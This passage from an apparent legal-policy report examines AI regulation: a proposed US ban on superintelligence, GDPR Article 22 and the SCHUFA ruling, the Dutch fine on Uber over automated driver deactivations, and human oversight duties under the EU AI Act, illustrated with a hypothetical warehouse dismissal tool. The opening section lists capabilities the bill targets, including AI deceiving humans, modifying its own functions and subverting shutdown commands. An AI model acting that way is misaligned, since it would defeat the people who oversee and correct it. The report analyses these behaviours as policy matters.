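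The bill also bans systems that are not yet superintelligent if they have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development". Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The sixth is probably subverting shutdown commands, which the sponsors' summary lists among the dangerous capabilities a new federal agency would have to remove.

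As Reason reads the bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy, even internally, a system that displays any one of these traits, and the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

*Reason* objects that the list describes AI that people already use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. *Reason* also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. Lawyers could argue over whether a doubling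 is "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier and leaves less room for dispute.

The objection is right about the text. The trait of deceiving humans looks even broader, since a chatbot that invents a plausible excuse has arguably shown it. A court could narrow the list by counting a trait only if it could lead to superintelligence in the system at issue, but people who face prison would want that requirement written into the text.

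The sponsors have not really answered this. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call, which is true of its temporary pause. Stan reports that the pause applies to systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, so it would stop work on the 400-billion-parameter model in the table but not on the 70-billion-parameter one. Casar's reply doesn't address the ban on precursor traits, which is a separate provision. The sponsors may also see no flaw here, since they cited the abilities of current models as a reason for the bill.

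Sherman went further in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposing to extend a definition of AI to processes that "may possess" the capability to threaten continuity of government, or "one or more indicator properties of self awareness". Evaluators can test whether a model helps someone design a weapon, but they have no accepted test for self-awareness. The word "may" would let a regulator act without such a test.

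Definitions based on ability cover systems that the compute thresholds miss, such as distilled models, efficiently trained models and agents with powerful tools, as long as they have a listed ability. But a developer may not learn that its system is illegal until after building it, which is especially harsh when the penalty is prison.

Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, or AI that designs and builds better AI. A narrower ban could avoid covering every chatbot that deceives someone. But it would need to define recursive self-improvement, and Reason notes that the existing bill uses the term once without defining it.

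## How much must a machine decide before the law applies?

Many laws on automated decisions apply only when people played too small a part in the decision, and may then require a person to review it. *Humans in the lead* (2026), produced by LOTI, London's public-sector technology office, with the law firm Shoosmiths, points out this double role of human review in UK data protection law.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, distinguishes human *involvement* from human *intervention*. According to its *What are the ADM safeguards?*, involvement happens during the decision and helps determine whether the rules on automated decision-making (ADM) apply. Intervention is a review that the affected person can request afterwards, but only if those rules apply. So if a manager properly considers a picker's dismissal beforehand, the picker has no right under these rules to have somebody review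 it.

### How "solely" entered European law

France's data protection act of January 1978 set different thresholds for courts and other decision-makers. When a court decision involved assessing someone's behaviour, the court could not base it on automated processing that profiled the person. Public bodies and private companies could use such a profile, as long as it was not the only basis for their decision. French legislators chose the looser rule for employers even though they had written a stricter one for courts.

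The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 adopted the looser rule. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing that evaluated things such as their performance at work. In 1992, while the directive was still a draft, the European Commission had described what is now called automation bias, warning that a human decision-maker may give a computer's result too much weight because it looks objective. But Article 15 left out most of the cases where that bias could occur, because they involve a person.

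In May 2018, Article 22(1) of the GDPR replaced Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive and kept the word "solely". It gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Profiling means automated evaluation of things like someone's work, health or reliability. The GDPR allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. It does not define "decision" or "solely".

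### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). The case is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA groups people with others who have similar characteristics to predict whether they will repay. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she challenged the rejection in a court in Wiesbaden,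 which referred the case to the CJEU.

The CJEU broke Article 22(1) into three conditions.

1. **There must be a decision.** The Court held that this concept is broad enough to include the result of calculating a credit score.
2. **The decision must be based solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
3. **The effect must be legal or similarly significant.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", which was enough.

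The score was therefore itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court worried that counting only the bank's refusal would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally lacks the information to explain it. The Court also settled an old argument by treating Article 22(1) as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

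After SCHUFA, a company is much less able to avoid the law by adding a nominal human step. Even if a bank clerk signs every refusal, the automated decision has already happened by then. The same argument could work against the warehouse company if it dismisses nearly everyone who gets a high number from Version B, the learned score.

The company would have two replies. First, SCHUFA involved separate businesses, each a "controller", meaning an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A vendor that scores workers on the warehouse's instructions usually isn't a controller, so the warehouse would be responsible for both the score and the dismissal, and the gap that worried the Court would be smaller. The Court's broad reading of "decision" still favours the worker, however. Second, the Court never defined "strongly". Following the score in almost every case is enough, but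 nobody knows whether following it four times in five would be.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 on 19 November 2025, as part of a package of amendments to data law that the European Parliament tracks in *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The new text would have listed when companies may make solely automated decisions and let them rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal kept the word "solely", so it would have changed what companies may do with automated decisions more than which decisions count as automated.

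National governments seem unconvinced by the proposed change to Article 22. They discussed the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) in February, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the Council's draft appears to drop the change. The reform is still pending, and the prohibition remains in force.

### The triggers compared

The UK kept the word "solely" but defined it as "no meaningful human involvement". Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rested on profiling. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations declaring that particular kinds of involvement are or are not meaningful. The same section sets a far weaker test for the intelligence services, which avoid the rules if a person merely has an opportunity to influence the decision.

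According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), Colorado's law has a broader trigger than California's privacy regulations. Colorado's law covers technology that "materially" influences a decision, while California's regulations cover technology that "substantially" replaces human decision-making.

Suppose Version B recommends dismissing 200 pickers, and a manager approves all 200 in an hour. That leaves 18 seconds for each worker.

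| Law | Trigger | What the law adds | Does it apply to the 200 approvals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | "solely" | No definition | Very likely |
| UK GDPR Article 22A | "no meaningful human involvement" | The extent of profiling must be considered | Very likely |
| UK rules for intelligence services | "entirely automated" | No "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision" | No, if an intelligence service used the tool |
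| California privacy regulations | "substantially replace" | A human must understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | Yes |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | "materially influence" | The technology's output may "make, guide, or assist" a decision | Yes |
| California SB 947 | "solely" | An employer may not dismiss on this basis | Disputed |
| California SB 947 | "primarily" | A human must corroborate the decision | Yes |

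Under the GDPR, the worker can argue either that the manager's approval was a token gesture or, relying on SCHUFA, that the score itself was the decision. UK courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it, so a British worker would do better to concentrate on the first argument and use the 18 seconds as evidence.

California's privacy regulations have the most detailed test of human involvement. The manager fails it, even with full authority to reject a recommendation, because 18 seconds is too short to analyse anything except the score. Under SB 947, the company would argue that it didn't rely "solely" on the software because a manager also approved each dismissal. That argument is much weaker against "primarily", since the manager considered little besides the score.

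In Colorado, how long the manager spends on each worker hardly matters. The law would still apply if the manager spent an hour on each one but gave the score real weight, whereas the UK and California privacy rules probably would not.

Version C, the agent, is the easy case if it sends the letters without asking anyone. Version A, the spreadsheet formula, is harder. According to the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a system that only applies a simple rule set by a human isn't making a decision of its own. The ICO's example is a shop's system that rejects certain payment cards. An employer could say that dismissing anyone who gets a third warning is the same kind of rule. The better view is that Version A does make decisions, because it evaluates a person's performance, which the shop's system doesn't. If the ICO's final guidance adopts the employer's view,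 the UK rules will have the same gap for written formulas as the EU AI Act.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

In joint guidelines finalised in February 2018, before the GDPR applied, European regulators warned companies that they can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. For review to be more than a token gesture, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

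In 2019 the ICO advised companies to monitor how often reviewers agree with a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). If reviewers routinely agree and cannot show that they assessed the output, their decisions may count as solely automated. Reviewers must also be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system.

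A reviewer who agrees with nearly every recommendation may still be reviewing carefully, because the software may be right. Suppose that 5% of the recommendations are mistaken, independently of one another, and that a careful reviewer would catch every mistake. The chance that such a reviewer approves all 200 is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500. If only 0.5% are mistaken, the chance is 0.995^200, or about 37%. A regulator therefore needs some idea of how often the system errs to interpret an unbroken run of approvals. The time spent on each file and the documents the manager opened are often better evidence of whether the review was careful.

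The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 is more specific. A reviewer should:

- assess the decision before it takes effect, while it can still change
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer must do this for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in its data doesn't count as human involvement either. The ICO also tells organisations to keep a record of what the reviewer did, which would help a tribunal.

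In one of the ICO's examples, which is close to the warehouse tool, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO calls this meaningful involvement. An employer would probably quote the example in its defence, since it leaves out how long the manager took and whether the manager asked why the employee was late. A manager might check that the system counted correctly in 18 seconds, but would need much longer to find out that a broken scanner had slowed a picker down, which is the kind of case where human review is most useful.

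The guidance is not binding. It will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), but on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had deactivated drivers for suspected fraud and said that employees in Kraków had reviewed their cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than a symbolic act, partly because the company hadn't explained its reviewers' qualifications and knowledge.

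The ruling matters for employers because having a review team did not settle whether the law applied. Uber knew how its reviews worked and the drivers did not, so it was fair to expect Uber to provide the details. In the Ola case, the court also ordered Ola to explain the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles it used to allocate work.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a similar view in September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports that the committee wrote that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee said the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

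The committee's condition of independence requires more than authority and training, because even a senior, well-trained manager may find it hard to form a separate view after seeing the score. Taken seriously, the condition might require managers to read the file before they see the score, a rule few employers will adopt voluntarily. The condition isn't law, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the government's deadline for responding to the committee passed without any commitments.

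### The €825 million fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest fine for automated decisions so far. The fine concerns drivers whose cases, according to the AP, nobody reviewed. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, from the EDPB, the EU's board of data protection regulators, summarises the decision.

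The case began when 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The organisation took their complaint to the French regulator in 2020 and added to it in 2021, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The EDPB places the incidents between 2018 and 2022, although some press reports give 2020 as the start.

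The AP found that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low. If low ratings persisted, the deactivation became permanent. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The AP also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions. It said the company had since stopped both violations.

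Even the temporary deactivations counted as significant, because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money through Uber. By the same reasoning, software that suspended a picker without pay would make a significant decision. A written warning is less clearly significant, though its significance is easier to argue when a third warning means dismissal.

According to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026), Uber's fine was about 46% of the maximum. The maximum was 4% of worldwide annual turnover, or about €1.78 billion on Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR.

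Uber calls the fine disproportionate and disputes some of the facts. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, the company says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and it has never automated a permanent deactivation. It says 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes the fraud suspensions, and the AP has not published a total.

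Uber also says that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports that Uber says it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. This suggests that it once did, although the wording may be the reporter's. Uber has appealed, and by October no court had given a final decision.

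If the AP's findings survive, the case will show that ignoring Article 22 can be very expensive, but not how much human review is enough. Rijo quotes the AP's deputy chair as saying that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". The Amsterdam rulings suggest that an 18-second look would not be enough, though a company could read the deputy chair's statement as allowing one.

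### What narrow and wide triggers encourage

If a law covers only fully automated decisions, employers have a reason to add a token reviewer. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing 200 dismissals takes a manager about 67 hours. Clicking through them takes one hour, and if that is enough to exempt the decisions, the company also avoids informing 200 workers and dealing with their objections.

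There is some evidence that employers overestimate human involvement in their decisions. The ICO worked with more than 30 employers on automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Many described their tools as supporting decisions, but there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance and sets expectations*. The ICO (2026) also cites inconsistent implementation of meaningful involvement in its impact assessment for the new guidance. The employers took part voluntarily, so the sample may not be typical. The finding also does not show that employers added reviewers to escape the law, since they may have misjudged what their tools were doing.

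Requiring *meaningful* involvement should improve the incentive, because only a real review takes the employer outside the rules. But under the UK's rules, an employer must tell a worker about an automated decision only if there was no meaningful involvement, and the employer is the first to judge whether there was. If it wrongly decides that its manager's approvals were meaningful, the picker gets no notice and may never learn that there was anything to challenge. She can still ask for a copy of her personal data, but she would need some reason to suspect that a score existed.

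Careful human review also removes legal protection that the person affected by a decision might still need. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the UK safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the result. For public authorities, Huq proposes filling this gap with the existing duty to make reasonable inquiries before deciding, which comes from a 1976 dispute over grammar schools in Tameside. Under this proposal, an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should also ask whether the system is suitable and reliable.

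This is a sensible use of old law, but it wouldn't catch many careless reviews. Courts largely let the authority choose its inquiries, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought them sufficient. The duty also comes from public law, so a picker at a private warehouse couldn't rely on it.

Colorado's wide trigger avoids much of this. Adding a manager doesn't exempt the employer as long as the score still materially influences the decision, and a worker doesn't have to prove that the manager was careless. But the duties also apply to employers who review properly. A company whose managers interview every flagged picker and reject half the recommendations still has to give notice that it uses the tool and explain the tool's role to each worker it dismisses. Some employers may decide that a useful tool isn't worth the paperwork. A wide trigger also gives them no reason to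 review carefully, so the law has to require that separately.

The employer can still argue about "materially". It might say that the manager would have dismissed the same worker without the score, and only the manager knows whether that is true. The dispute then moves from how carefully a person reviewed the output to how much the output mattered, which is no easier to prove.

A wide trigger, like a broad definition, is easiest to justify when the duties are light. Telling a worker that software played a part costs an employer little, and it would help workers discover human reviews that weren't real. A ban or an expensive review needs a narrower trigger. SB 947 roughly follows this pattern, using "solely" for its ban and "primarily" for its duty to corroborate.

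## What human oversight does the EU AI Act require?

The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply to every high-risk system, however much or little it decides. They don't depend on a trigger such as "solely", so an employer can't avoid them by adding a manager's signature. Article 14 covers how the provider designs the system, and Article 26 covers whom the deployer assigns to oversee it. Both will apply to Version B, the learned dismissal score, from 2 December 2027.

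### The provider's duties

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems, including with suitable interface tools, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use.

Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. For a picker, the relevant right is probably protection against unjustified dismissal under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Oversight must also deal with "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If the vendor sells Version B as an aid to managers, a manager who approves every name without looking is arguably misusing it in a way the vendor should have expected.

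Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. A provider could therefore build in very little and leave most of the work to the deployer, as long as the measures are proportionate to the risk. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the measures.

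Article 14(4) lists what the people in charge must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

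The last item is easiest to picture for a machine with moving parts. For Version B, a safe state presumably means that no more notices go out and flagged workers keep their jobs and pay while someone investigates.

The provider only has to make these things possible. Whether anyone does them depends on the deployer.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification. These systems identify people, usually from a distance and without their participation, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer can't act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement doesn't cover a fingerprint reader that only checks whether a worker is who she says she is.

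Recital 73 eases the two-person verification rule. It allows the system's operator to be one of the two people, and suggests that it could be enough for the logs to record both verifications automatically.

A second checker helps most when the two checkers make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly accepts one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, they will both accept only one in 25. But if the same resemblance misleads them both, or they trust the software equally, the rate could stay close to one in five. Having them work separately reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

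The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception removes the second check where people may need it most. Under Article 26(10), however, police who search recorded footage for a suspect can't rely solely on a match to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

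Article 14 is oddly stricter about identifying a worker on camera than about dismissing her. If the warehouse company used cameras to identify a picker who left early (assuming data protection law allowed it), two people would have to confirm the match before the company could discipline her. But if Version B recommended dismissing her, Article 14 would not expressly require anyone to confirm the recommendation.

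### The employer's duties

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with suitable "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The Act doesn't define support, but support should include enough time, since even a trained manager with full authority can't examine 200 files in an hour.

The employer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and tell workers and their representatives before using it. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. For example, it might find that Version B gives high scores to workers who took leave because of a disability.

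Article 26 also requires deployers that control the input data to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty could help a picker with a broken scanner more than a reviewer would, because a manager who sees only her low speed can't tell that the scanner caused it.

Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. An employer will probably cite this if a regulator asks why one manager handles every dismissal.

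### An arrangement for Version B

Neither article explains how to organise oversight in a particular workplace. The table gives one arrangement for Version B that would probably comply.

| Task | Vendor (provider) | Warehouse company (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the score | Explains that the score imitates past managers, and publishes how often it disagreed with them on each shift | Trains its managers on these limits, using cases from its own warehouse |
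| Resisting automation bias | Shows the worker's file first, and the score only after the manager has recorded a view | Limits how many files a manager handles in a day |
| Interpreting the output | Displays the main factors behind each score | Gives managers the scanner fault reports and the worker's own account |
| Overriding | Makes rejecting a recommendation as quick as approving it | Lets managers reject recommendations without a penalty or a superior's consent |
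| Stopping | Provides a control that holds all pending notices | Decides who may use it and when, for example if dismissals triple in a week |
| Keeping records | Logs when a manager opens each file and what the manager decides | Keeps the logs for at least six months and checks them for patterns |
| Informing people | Describes the oversight measures in the instructions | Tells workers and their representatives before it starts using the tool |

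Some of these entries go beyond the Act's text. The Act requires a way to stop the system, six months of logs and notice to workers, but it doesn't mention hiding the score or limiting a manager's caseload. Its requirement that logs identify the people who check results applies only to remote biometric identification. If a vendor left those identities out of Version B's logs, careless review would be much harder to detect.

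The caseload limit would cost the most. To fit 67 hours of proper review into a working week, the company would need either a shorter list or four managers who each spend four hours a day on it.

If the company built Version B itself, it would have to do everything in both columns.

### What the Act leaves out

Articles 14 and 26 do not require a person to make every decision. The company could let Version B send notices automatically while a supervisor watches a dashboard and can stop it. Article 22 of the GDPR would usually prohibit this, but that is a separate law with its own exceptions. A regulator could also argue that only case-by-case review is proportionate when people's jobs are at stake. That argument is reasonable, though the AI Act's text is inconclusive on this point.

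Article 2(11), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the EU and its member states to keep or adopt rules that are more favourable to workers than the Act's own. A national parliament could therefore require a manager to decide every dismissal.

The Act also sets no minimum rate of overrides. A manager who approves all 200 recommendations does not breach Article 14 or 26 for that reason alone. This is sensible because a quota would force managers to reject some correct recommendations and wouldn't show that they had examined any of them.

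The lack of a specific test of whether oversight works is harder to defend. Article 14 requires that people *can* effectively oversee a high-risk system, and Article 9 requires providers to test such systems for compliance with requirements that include this one. But neither article requires the test to involve real managers or specifies how many of the system's mistakes they should catch. Providers of employment tools also assess their own compliance before sale. A vendor could check that the override button works without testing whether managers use it when the score is wrong.

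### Why a duty of awareness is hard to enforce

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The reference dates from the Commission's 2021 draft, and they found little in the legislative history to explain why the drafters chose this bias and ignored others. The Act does not name the opposite bias, though people sometimes trust an algorithm too little even when it is more accurate than a human.

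Their main criticism is that the express duty falls on the wrong party, or on only one of the right ones. The vendor controls the interface and instructions, while the employer controls the manager's workload, training and working conditions, and whether anyone holds the manager accountable for mistakes. Research links all of these to automation bias, but only the provider has an express duty to enable awareness of it. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat this as a duty to notify, which the vendor of Version B could meet by adding a line warning managers not to rely too much on the score.

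Deployers seem ready to leave the problem to vendors. An adviser writing for IAPP calls "That is the vendor's job" a common misconception among companies that use high-risk systems.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers have an implied duty too, because Article 26's requirement of competence, training and support should be read together with Article 14. This reading is plausible and would cover a manager's workload. But an employer would reply that the legislators mentioned automation bias in Article 14 and left it out of Article 26. For a large company, fines for breaching either article can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and a court may hesitate to impose one for breaching an implied duty.

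Awareness is also difficult to prove because it is a state of mind. One bad decision can't show automation bias, because the manager might have made the same mistake without the score. Psychologists usually establish a bias through experiments with many decisions, and recreating a company's oversight process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine the training materials, the working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. A record of 200 approvals at 18 seconds each would give such an expert useful evidence.

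Even an expert may not know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier use the example of a hiring tool whose provider considers it a sign of unfairness if women are selected at less than 80% of the rate for men. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which fails the provider's test. But the employer's overseer may judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed percentage. If nobody agrees that the tool was wrong, it is hard to prove that the overseer trusted it too much.

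A narrower reading of Article 14 would avoid some of these problems. A regulator would check only whether the vendor designed the interface and instructions to make managers aware of the bias, which doesn't require knowing what any manager was thinking. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and measures that nobody has assessed may have no effect. Their argument is better on the purpose of the law, but regulators could enforce only the narrower duty now.

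Trying to reduce automation bias can also make people reject good recommendations. For dismissals, this risk is fairly acceptable, because keeping a slow worker against Version B's advice does less harm than following bad advice and wrongly dismissing someone. In hiring, however, rejecting a good recommendation can harm the candidate the tool recommended.

### Can standards fill the gap?

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the European standards for the AI Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. The oversight duty could then change as psychologists learn more, without an amendment to the Act. A standard might include a checklist of known causes and remedies, verified by psychologists. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement experimentally could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies would require anything so costly.

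This would improve the provider's side. European standards organisations write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites one in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to that standard meets the requirements the standard covers. If a harmonised standard required evidence that managers notice wrong scores, a one-line warning would no longer be a safe way to comply.

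A harmonised standard would do less for employers' duties, where much of the problem lies. Under Article 40(1), the presumption of conformity covers the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. The draft standard on human oversight is likewise "primarily intended" for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project page from DIN, Germany's standards institute.

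A standard could still affect employers indirectly by requiring vendors to state in their instructions how many files a manager can properly review in a day, since Article 26 requires employers to follow those instructions. But employers would cite their freedom to organise their resources, and vendors have little commercial reason to write instructions that make their products expensive to use.

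Guidelines from the European Commission may be a better way to reach deployers. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended Article 96 to require the Commission's guidelines on high-risk duties to cover Article 26 too. The guidelines could explain that "support" includes time and give examples of adequate caseloads. They won't be binding, but a regulator could use them to show what an employer should have known.

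The standard is late. *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, an entry by Serbia's standards institute, ISS, describes an earlier plan for one document on logging, transparency and human oversight. Human oversight later became a separate third part. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The drafting committee has to deal with those comments and agree on a final text before the Commission can cite it. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guideline suggesting measures for complying with Article 14.

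The secrecy of the process is also a problem, because outside psychologists can't easily correct a standard's assumptions about managers if they can't follow the drafting. On 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

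### The postponement

The late standards were one of the main reasons the EU postponed the high-risk rules. In the recitals of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council also blame delays in setting up national authorities and say compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including hiring and dismissal | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
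| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Some advice from 2026 still gives the old date for employment tools. IAPP, for example, told deployers to plan for 2 August 2026 unless lawmakers formally amended the law, which they later did.

Sources also give different dates for the EU's adoption of the amendment because it passed in stages. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records Parliament's vote on 16 June. The Council approved the text on 29 June, and the two institutions signed it on 8 July, the date in the amendment's official title.

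The regulation left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but changed several related rules. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy, only to support its development. They must still assign trained people to oversee high-risk systems. For AI in some regulated products, the Commission can now limit Article 14 where product law gives equivalent protection. AI in machinery, which could include a warehouse robot, moves to the machinery rules, to which the Commission must add matching requirements.

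Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU only gave itself more time. This is a fair description of Articles 14 and 26, but the extra time matters more than it seems to because of an exemption for older systems.

Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. If the vendor lawfully sells a single copy of Version B in November 2027, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting Article 14. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so the warehouse company would also be exempt from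 Article 26.

The original Act had a similar exemption, but the postponement gives vendors 16 more months to qualify for it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Private employers have no such deadline and could use an exempt tool as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Vendors will probably argue that retraining the tool each year on new dismissal records isn't a significant change.

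## When must a person make or review the decision?

Under the EU AI Act, an employer can largely choose how its managers oversee a dismissal tool. Other laws specify when a person must be involved in an individual case. Some require a person to make the decision. California's SB 947 lets an employer rely mainly on software, but a person must corroborate the result before the employer acts on it. The GDPR, the UK GDPR and Colorado's new law give people a right to have a human review a decision that has already gone against them.

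### Decisions that only a person may take

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), software used by health insurers may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, after considering the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The rule covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so it applies whether or not the tool makes inferences.

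Insurers can probably automate approvals, because the ban on software mentions only outcomes that hurt the patient, and health plan staff can approve a request without a medical licence. However, the statute also reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, which, read literally, would include approvals. Stricter rules for denials make sense because a mistaken denial can harm the patient's health, while a mistaken approval costs the insurer some money. A similar law for warehouses would let Version B, the learned score, clear a picker automatically but not dismiss one.

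Insurers usually have five business days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases. They must also give the requesting doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial, which is a simple way to keep people from blaming the software. But SB 1120 doesn't limit how many denials a physician can sign in an hour.

California's *SB 574* (2026) forbids attorneys to delegate "the practice of law" to generative AI but doesn't define that practice. It also sets conditions for lawyers who use such tools "to assist". The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) makes these rules sound stricter than they are. It describes them as prohibiting lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs, to AI, but the phrase "core legal work" does not appear in the law.

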